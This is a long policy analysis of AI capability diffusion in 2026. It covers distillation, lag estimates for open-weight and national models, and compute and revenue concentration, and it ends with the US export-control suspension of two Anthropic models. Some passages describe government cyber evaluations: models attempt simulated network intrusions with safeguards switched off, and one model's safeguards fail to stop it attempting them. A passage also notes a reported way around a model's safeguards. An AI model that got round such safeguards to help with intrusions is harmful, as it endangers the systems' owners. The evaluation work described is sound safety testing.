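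The American view seems too strong in DeepSeek's case, at least on Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the number of examples the company generated for its own small distilled models. A small number of well-chosen examples can still help a lot, as Muennighoff's team at Stanford showed, and DeepSeek may also have used other American models. The case against Moonshot and MiniMax is stronger, because they accounted for about 3.4 million and 13 million exchanges respectively. But a model's answers don't reveal its internal design, so Moonshot could not have copied K3's attention method or its way of balancing experts from Claude.

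ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers in 2023 from distilling rivals' models, even though he expected this to slow the company's progress, according to Stan's *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (2026). ByteDance has still built strong models, so a Chinese company can evidently do so without distillation. But the comparison with the start-ups is rough, because ByteDance has many more chips than any of them.

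The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. American firms are now trying harder to detect and block the accounts used for it. If they succeed and Chinese models then fall further behind, the US government's explanation will look much more convincing.

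## How far behind the largest firms are these models?

In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best American model on a broad set of tests. On private tests and in cybersecurity, the gap has been closer to six months. National models and those from start-ups in other countries are mostly further behind, although hardly anyone has measured their lag in months.

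### How to measure a lag

A lag is the time between when a leading model first reached a certain score and when a smaller developer's model reached it too. Both scores have to be on the same scale, which is hard to arrange. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging all past models by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its era. A test can't separate two models if both get nearly everything right, as strong models do on old tests, or if both fail, as weak models do on new ones.

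Changes to the tests also make scores hard to compare over time. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 54 in April. By July the second-best open-weight model had only 51.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, so the company must have made the index harder in between. To compare models over several years, researchers therefore use scales built for that purpose, such as the one in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks, or the separate Progress Index from Artificial Analysis.

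Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index. His calculation for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro needs only three dates:

- Around 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the first public closed model to score at least 337.
- On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. The lag was 64 days.
- On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 now led with 368.

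The first figure measures how quickly Moonshot follows the leaders, and the second measures how old the best available level of ability is for people who use only open weights. Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro as a service in October, before publishing the weights, so the company itself was less than 64 days behind.

The estimated lag also depends on how strictly researchers define catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months by this rule, and six if the open model's original score had to be higher. The average gap in scores was 8 points,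 about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the four-month estimate looks generous to open models.

These figures exclude unreleased models. The largest firms have stronger models that they have withheld for safety or commercial reasons, so their real lead is probably longer. DeepMind kept Gopher unannounced for a year, so an estimate based on public models would have overstated DeepMind's lag behind GPT-3 by a year.

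### The best Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, usually finds longer lags than Epoch AI does. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

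The gap between models in the July assessment varied widely with the choice of test. On one set of advanced school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench, a private test written by CAISI that requires a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language. An index made up mostly of tests like the mathematics set would show almost no gap.

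Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, which would mean a lag of two months at most. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its private software test, which means a lag of more than four months. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, also allowed for benchmarks overstating the model's ability, and guessed that K3 was about six months behind, and at least four.

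In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cybersecurity by giving models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer exercises in simulated networks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and nearly seven months earlier on one of the long exercises. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag for GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

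| Published in 2026 | Source | Model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI, in Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | Best open model each day | General | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| October | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
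| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release, then 3 |

The estimates don't show a clear, steady trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag had shrunk from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In Raschka's figures, the lag at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. But Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was only 71 days behind in 2024, so the recent improvement mostly brings open models back to where they were then.

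The gap in points may not have changed much either. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Fable 5.2 scores 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 on this index as well, it is 8 points behind the leader, Fable 5.2, which is the same as the average gap early in the year.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

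UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot published the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and measures how far a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The second, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts at it, each limited to 100 million tokens.

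| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The exact percentages are from The Decoder. K3 also completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the ability to break into a weakly defended network without human help is no longer limited to a small group of closed models.

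The gap in cybersecurity is much wider than K3's general scores suggest. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5 in the same month. The gap is partly because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had improved unusually fast in cybersecurity that April, and open-weight models had not yet followed. Open-weight models have since caught up somewhat. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the newer Moonshot model did about as well as a closed model from June on three new network exercises, but that the overall lag has "broadly held".

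UK AISI and CAISI rightly call the July results preliminary. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models. Moonshot was still hosting K3, which limited the tests the institutes could run, and they based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and had a route deliberately left open for the attacker. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

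### Start-ups outside China

Nobody appears to have published a lag in months for Mistral, Cohere or the other start-ups outside China, but Raschka's ranking gives a minimum. The best American open-weight model on 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Open-weight models in the ranking from American start-ups such as Thinking Machines and Reflection AI must therefore be at least 177 days behind. Mistral's Large 4 must be at least three months behind, because K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, is itself at least that far behind.

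Large 4 may not be much worse than that minimum. On long software tasks, its reported score was just above GLM-5.3's and well above Beam's, Reflection's model. But these figures come from the companies and cover only one kind of work, and each company benefits from choosing which test to announce. Artificial Analysis gave Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini 20 points in November, but this newer score is even less informative about the gap, because the company designed the model to do a lot with few parameters, not to compete with the leaders.

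There are too few dated scores to tell whether these start-ups are catching up. American open-weight models as a whole have fallen further behind, from 71 days with Llama 3.1 to 175 days with Ergo, but both models came from large firms.

### National models

CNAS writes that all the national models trained from scratch "lag far behind the frontier", but gives no figure. The best evidence comes from South Korea, where Artificial Analysis scored the competition's four second-round models on its index in the summer of 2026. The leading closed model had about 60 points at the time. Motif's model reached 78% of that score, and the three that stayed in the competition reached 52% to 62%. The science ministry's original target was 95%.

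Motif's model came out in July and scored lower than GLM-5.2, which CAISI considered equal to a model from December 2025. If the two sets of tests rank models similarly, a rough estimate puts Motif more than seven months behind and the other three teams further back.

Whether the gap is narrowing or widening varies by country. SK Telecom may be gaining on the leaders, since A.X K2 was a large improvement on A.X K1. Many national projects have money for only one model, which falls further behind over time without a successor.

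### Where a smaller model does as well

General indexes give little weight to smaller languages or specialised tasks, where national models have their best results. In 2025 AI Singapore reported that its third-generation SEA-LION model with 9 billion parameters beat models of similar size in South-East Asian languages, including the Google model it was built on. AI Singapore also developed the test suite, SEA-HELM. The result is good evidence that extra regional text helps a small model, but it doesn't show that SEA-LION can beat the largest firms' best models in Thai or Indonesian.

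Ticino's translation model has the same weakness. CNAS reports that it beat Meta's Llama 4 Scout, but doesn't say who wrote or ran the test. Epoch AI gives Scout about 131 points on its index, close to the 129 for OpenAI's GPT-4o from November 2024. Scout was therefore roughly two years behind the frontier by the time CNAS described the canton's model. The comparison is loose because translation is only one skill.

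A Portuguese experiment used a more demanding comparison. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compares a chatbot built by University of Lisbon researchers with the one a large technology company supplies for the Portuguese government's website. Both look up the relevant official pages before answering. The researchers ran theirs on Gervásio, a family of models they made by training Meta's Llama further on Portuguese. They wrote 146 short questions and used a Google model to help produce a longer version of each. Another model then scored every answer from 0 to 5 by how closely its meaning matched the official text.

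| System | Short questions | Longer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with official pages | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| The government's commercial chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Gervásio 8B with official pages | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The top two systems are practically tied. But the same group built the winner and wrote the test, and Llama 3.3 70B, from which the group had made the larger Gervásio, marked the answers. It might give higher scores to answers phrased like its own. The commercial supplier's model is also unknown, so it may not have been one of the best available when the team tested it in October 2025.

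Access to official pages added more to Gervásio's score than the Portuguese training did. Branco and colleagues did not test plain Llama with the same pages, and it might have done nearly as well. Their result therefore supports locally run models more than national ones. It also applies only to larger models, since the 8-billion-parameter version did badly even with the pages. The 70-billion-parameter version rejected 6% of proper questions as off-topic. In a load test, it produced short answers for 100 simultaneous users within about half a minute, using ten Nvidia L40 chips, which a government could probably afford.

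### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) offers one explanation for these results. It describes two effects of better chips and training methods. The access effect is that a given level of ability becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that every developer can do more with its existing budget. Suppose a start-up has $10 million, a large firm has $1 billion, and training becomes ten times as efficient. The start-up can now build what used to cost $100 million, but the large firm can build what would have cost $10 billion.

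AISI paid $12.50 per task at list prices for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, on tasks that both models solved every time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier models within a year.

The performance effect is also visible in Epoch AI's index, where the leading score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The best open-weight models had to improve substantially just to stay about 8 points behind. American firms also have far more computing power. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

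But the two effects can't explain why the Chinese lag is so short. Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably used around a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, Moonshot would need almost four years to match a run the size of Grok 4's. In practice, Chinese start-ups have needed much less time. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, slightly higher than Grok 4, from July 2025, and roughly estimates that K2.5 took about 1/86 of the compute to train. The comparison with Grok 4 overstates Moonshot's efficiency, because GPT-5 scored higher than either model with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute. But GPT-5 still used 11 times as much compute as K2.5 and scored less than two points more.

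Chinese start-ups must therefore be gaining from something besides cheaper computing. Published research, better training data, distillation and heavier use of reinforcement learning could all contribute. Pilz, Heim and Brown's account fits the Korean models better, since Korean teams can now build what only the leaders could a few years ago but are still far behind them.

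## Has the spread made AI less concentrated?

Many more organisations can build a language model than in 2020, but ownership of the computing power behind AI has become more concentrated, and two American companies earn more than half of the industry's revenue. South Korean teams, for example, train their own large models, but they use American chips, and their models earn very little compared with those two companies.

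### Three ways to count models

How concentrated model building looks depends on which models a list includes. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models released in 2025. American organisations helped to make 50 of them, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones 5, while Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, a total of 42. South Korea ranked third largely because of LG AI Research, which released four.

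Epoch AI's researchers compile the list by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, matter historically or are widely cited. Most national models would struggle to qualify, since they are useful at home but rarely the best in the world at anything. Frequent releases also raise a company's count. Anthropic had only 7 models on the list, although it was earning more than OpenAI by the summer of 2026.

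Epoch AI also keeps a wider record of publicly documented models, including small and obscure ones. By the end of 2025 it listed 1,618 from the United States, 849 from China, 666 from Europe and Central Asia, and 330 from the rest of East Asia and the Pacific, according to Stanford HAI. Canada had 125, the Middle East and North Africa 74, South Asia 21 and Latin America 2. These last figures are probably too low, because developers in poorer regions document their models less systematically. The record includes none of the small African-language models, such as AfriBERTa.

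A third list, from Rahman and colleagues, includes every model that took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, regardless of how well it performs. According to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, the list grew from 81 models in March 2024 to 221 that October, perhaps partly because Epoch AI was searching more thoroughly. National shares hardly changed, with American developers still accounting for over half of the models and Chinese developers for about a quarter.

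| List | How a model gets on it | US | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | Epoch AI judges it important | 53% | 32% | 16% |
| All recorded models to 2025 | Its developer documents it publicly | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Models above 10²³ FLOP, March 2024 | Its known training compute is high enough | 53% | 23% | 23% |

The shares are approximate because some models have authors in several countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*, which uses the third list, counts such a model once for each of those countries.

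The fixed threshold becomes easier to pass every year. Grok 4 used about 5,000 times as much computing as the threshold requires. Developers who publish details are also more likely to appear on the list. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues knew of another 86 models, including Anthropic's Claude 3, that might have passed the threshold, but they could not confirm how much computing was used to train them.

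These lists all count a large model the same as a small one. When Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of the notable models instead of counting them, the United States and China have nearly all of it. Epoch AI finds that every model to lead its capabilities index since 2023 has been American. Even on the widest list, Europe's model count grew more slowly than the American count between 2018 and 2025, about fivefold compared with nearly sevenfold. The count for East Asia outside China grew more than eightfold.

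### Who has the computing power

CNAS puts 90% of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives them about 82% of the computing power added since 2022, most of it American. The two figures are not directly comparable, because CNAS relies on a 2025 study of large chip clusters, while the newer estimate uses customs records and also counts chips in smaller installations. Counting smaller installations makes other countries' share look somewhat larger, but these installations are of little use for training a frontier model.

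Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share rose even though national programmes were growing quickly over the same period.

Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies, and their share had been falling (Epoch AI). That figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including the median estimate would raise China's share to about 9%. The gap is unlikely to close soon, because the research firm Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to invest about $139 billion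 in AI infrastructure in 2026, against roughly $800 billion for American data centres.

The companies that own the chips are not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and Google's and Meta's laboratories together probably used less than half. The rest went to other work, such as serving the cloud companies' other customers. A smaller developer can therefore still rent a thousand chips if it can pay for them. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares of computing power to keep growing in 2026.

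Even fewer companies can supply the chips. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI, and chips designed by Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. Google is a serious rival to Nvidia. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The third-quarter shipments equalled nearly an eighth of all the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some large customers can therefore choose between Nvidia's and Google's designs, but both companies are American. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the figure could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory.

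Nvidia and AMD both rely on TSMC, in Taiwan, which makes virtually every leading AI chip, though it began production at a site in the United States in 2025. Three companies lead in the fast memory that these chips need, and two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. South Korea therefore matters more to the world's AI for its memory chips than for its models.

### What a national data centre changes

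Most national programmes buy from the same suppliers. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects in CNAS's index have a named foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all projects have an American partner. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Its real share is probably higher, because the index lists no chip supplier for some projects, such as the University of Cape Town's shared computers.

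The share of projects without a disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in April 2026 to 37% in the August update. This is weak evidence that governments are finding more suppliers at home. The entry for A.X K1, for example, lists only Korean partners, although SK Telecom trained the model on more than a thousand Nvidia chips. Newer projects may also have yet to choose their suppliers.

CNAS argues that building a national data centre only moves a country's dependence on American technology to another layer of the stack. A ministry that rents computing from Amazon depends every day on Amazon's prices and software, and on American law. If it buys its own machines instead, it needs Nvidia for the chips, probably an American company such as Dell or HPE for the servers, and American permission to import the most advanced chips. Choosing a different chip company often doesn't reduce this dependence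 much. France's Adastra2 supercomputer avoids Nvidia by using 112 chips from AMD, but AMD is also American, as is HPE, which built the machine.

Owning a data centre still has some value, because a cloud company can suspend a customer within hours, whereas machines already in the country will keep running for years even if a chip company refuses to sell the next generation. This makes a government safer from a sudden cut-off but does little to stop it falling behind. Kazakhstan's dependence on chip suppliers caused problems from the start, when American export controls delayed the Nvidia chips for its first supercomputer.

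### Who gets the users and the money

People use a wider range of models than they pay for. On the marketplace OpenRouter, the share of Chinese models rose from around 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to Bloomberg figures cited by the asset manager Evli. This share is surely higher than in the market as a whole, because OpenRouter's customers tend to shop around. It also excludes direct purchases, such as those a bank makes from Anthropic. But Chinese chatbots have large audiences too. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users and DeepSeek's app about 130 million, while ChatGPT has around 900 million weekly users.

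Revenue is much more concentrated. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion by the end of July 2026 and OpenAI at over $40 billion in August. It also cites an estimate of about $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June, when the figure was heading towards $200 billion. Together the two companies earned between half and 60% of the total. The comparison slightly favours Anthropic because Anthropic counts the full price when a customer buys through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

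The main Chinese developers together had about a tenth of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports Rhodium's estimates of about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, $1 billion for Moonshot, $800 million for MiniMax and $500 million for DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek's revenue at about $1 billion. Mistral and Cohere each earn roughly $400 million a year, and their combined revenue is less than 1% of OpenAI and Anthropic's.

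### Why the best models might come from few companies

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek argue that there are reasons to expect concentration. A developer pays for training once, however many customers it has, and serving one more customer costs comparatively little, so the largest supplier has the lowest training cost per customer. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to build and $1 per million tokens to run. A company that sells 100 trillion tokens needs $11 per million to break even, and a company that sells ten times as many needs only $2. The bigger company can attract more customers by charging less or by spending the difference on a better model. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards a natural monopoly, but they expected strong competition among models behind the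 frontier.

The usual reply is that open weights and cheap imitation limit what the leaders can charge. Once someone publishes the weights of a model that is nearly as good, anyone with chips can sell access to it, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. Distillation lets followers catch up without repeating all of the leader's work. On this view, a leader can charge extra only during the few months before others catch up.

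Events in 2026 support the reply for models behind the frontier. Z.ai put GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price on 26 August and published the weights the same day. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, citing Epoch AI's research, reports that 12 other companies were offering the model a day later and 26 by 15 September, eight of them for less than Z.ai charged. In 20 days Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. DeepSeek gets only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

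The leaders have felt much less pressure. Rhodium estimates that Anthropic keeps about 65% of its revenue after paying the direct costs of its service, compared with about 45% for DeepSeek, 26% for Z.ai and 18% for MiniMax (凤凰网, *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue grew about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, while much cheaper Chinese models were a few months behind. Many customers evidently think a small lead is worth a high price, probably because a programmer's time costs more than the tokens.

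Vipra and Korinek's distinction therefore holds up well, but "natural monopoly" looks too strong. At the start of 2025, Anthropic had about $1 billion of the two leaders' combined $6.5 billion in annual revenue. By August 2026 it had $65 billion of $105 billion. Anthropic overtook its larger rival in less than two years, so the market is open to competition, at least among companies that can raise tens of billions of dollars. Serving customers also costs more than it does for ordinary software. If Anthropic keeps 65 cents of each dollar, it spends the other 35 on running the service, and OpenAI reportedly spends $3.9 billion a year on serving users who don't pay.

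It is less certain that open weights will continue to hold prices down. Developers of open models have to fund their next model while other companies collect much of the money from the current one. Moonshot wants up to 30% of what the big cloud companies earn from Kimi K3, but its licence may be hard to enforce because it is legally unclear whether anyone can hold copyright in a model's weights. Z.ai is a more hopeful case, since its annual revenue rate rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August even though rivals could sell its open models. If investors lost patience, or if large firms absorbed more of these start-ups through licence-and-hire deals, the leading companies would have less reason to keep prices down.

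### Selling sovereignty

The concentration of chips and cloud computing has also given American companies a new business selling AI infrastructure and services to governments. Nvidia offers them "AI factories", ready-designed data centres with the chips, networking and software included. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) finds AI factories in 25 countries, from Ecuador to Vietnam, and cites reports that sovereign AI brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. It also finds 18 projects under OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments local versions of ChatGPT and, in about half the cases, a part in building data centres.

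Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell "sovereign" clouds. These differ mainly in who runs them, which determines what the customer is protected from.

| Type of cloud | What the customer gains | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The American company runs it, with extra controls | Data stays in the country, and the customer can hold the encryption keys | A company that must obey American orders |
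| A local company runs it on American technology, such as France's S3NS, built on Google's cloud | Some protection against American legal demands for data | Google's or Microsoft's technology |
| A disconnected system on the customer's premises | It can keep running if the outside connection fails | American hardware and software |

Critics call much of this "sovereignty washing". A country that buys a complete Nvidia system will find it expensive to switch to AMD or Intel, because it would have to rewrite a lot of code. OpenAI's government customers can't inspect or modify the models they use. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their European services in court, and Meinhardt and colleagues take this as an admission that the extra controls don't remove American jurisdiction. Contracts can also change for commercial reasons. For example, OpenAI shelved its Stargate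 project in Britain on its own initiative.

Yew and colleagues compare these deals with the concessions that gave British and American oil companies exclusive rights to land in the twentieth-century Middle East. They accept that the comparison is imperfect, since AI companies, unlike the oil companies, say they are bringing a resource in rather than taking one out. But they suspect that AI companies can extract something too. Iceland's partnership with OpenAI fits this suspicion, because Meinhardt and colleagues report that Iceland offered high-quality language data in return for access. Iceland may well have got a good deal, since it wanted AI systems to handle Icelandic properly and probably couldn't pay for its own frontier model.

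The sellers argue that partial control is better than none. OpenAI says it isn't trying to help countries own their models, and argues that real independence is out of reach for most of them. Meinhardt and colleagues partly agree. They found that many of the products keep government records in the country, and that some give local developers access to advanced chips for the first time. But they conclude that the products more often rearrange dependence than remove it, even though their institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers advises Google.

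Partial control is worth paying for when it protects against a specific danger the buyer faces. A hospital that fears foreign access to patient records gains a lot from holding its own encryption keys, and an army that fears losing service needs a system that runs without an outside connection. No product on the list helps a government whose main fear is American policy itself, because the sellers' strongest competitors are American too. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology a deal transfers and tracing what happens to the country's data. A buyer could start by asking whether its own engineers could run the system after the contract ends.

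## What does a country gain from a model of its own?

Governments often justify a national model as protection against a foreign supplier cutting off their access. In June 2026 an American company cut off its customers on the US government's orders, so the argument can now be tested against a real case.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and the more specialised Mythos 5. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use them, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States, among them Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody, while its other models stayed on sale.

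The US government was worried about a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the evidence minor and said other public models could do the same things. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence for certain dealings. The department often sends such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says Commerce relied on two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows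 interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers goods that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown, a law firm, found that both uses were new. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology. Since 2009 it had also advised companies that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A rule about a few named countries was also an odd basis for a worldwide ban. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

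The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said the organisations it could now supply were American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. The whole order ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). Users abroad regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

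### How other governments reacted

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced AI, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He asked the United States to share its best models, and promised more money for French AI in case it did not. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed supplying such models through trusted partners. The French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, wrote in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that a foreign "kill switch" was no longer a hypothesis, and called for European computing power and frontier research.

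Over the following months, governments both moved closer to the United States and spent more at home. In late June, soon after the order, the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of states that cooperates on AI supply chains. The EU opened its gigafactory tender on 30 July, and Canada agreed to buy its stake in Cohere in October. In November, Canada and other governments called for advanced AI that is "widely available to all" in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

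The order probably did more to strengthen the case for this spending than to cause it. The EU, for example, had announced its gigafactories 16 months earlier and published a package of measures on technological sovereignty just before the suspension.

Rival developers reacted faster. Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its new model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that all three were responses to the American policy. The developers could not have trained these models after the order, so it can at most have changed when they released them and how they advertised them.

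### What a national model would have changed

A national model would have made little difference to most people who lost Fable 5. They could still use Anthropic's older models or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were almost certainly better than anything a government had paid for. Even the best model in South Korea's competition, released a month later, scored below GLM-5.2, which anybody could download from 13 June.

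Much of the harm came from how suddenly the service stopped. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose automated work halted in the middle of a task. Buying Fable 5 through one of the big cloud platforms did not help, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and the model disappeared from all of the platforms at once. These businesses needed a second supplier, whose model could have come from almost anywhere, and a tested way of switching to it.

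Cybersecurity teams had a harder problem, because the suspended models were unusually good at finding software flaws. No national model could have replaced them, and open-weight models were four to seven months behind in this field. A state would have needed a frontier model of its own to avoid this loss.

A domestic model would matter much more if the US government cut off all American models, or if the cut-off lasted for years. Users would then need a model that no American official could switch off, either a national model or an open-weight one running on local machines. The national model has the advantage only where a government won't accept the available foreign open-weight models, as some ministries won't accept Chinese ones.

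### Control over training and control over inference

A country controls training if it can produce new models itself, and inference if it can keep running a model it already has. The June order interrupted inference, which a country can protect without training a model.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most states can afford to control inference but not the training of frontier models. They estimate that domestic computers running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning a model for a national language would cost single-digit millions, and employing people to test and operate these systems would cost tens of millions a year. These are their own estimates, good only to an order of magnitude.

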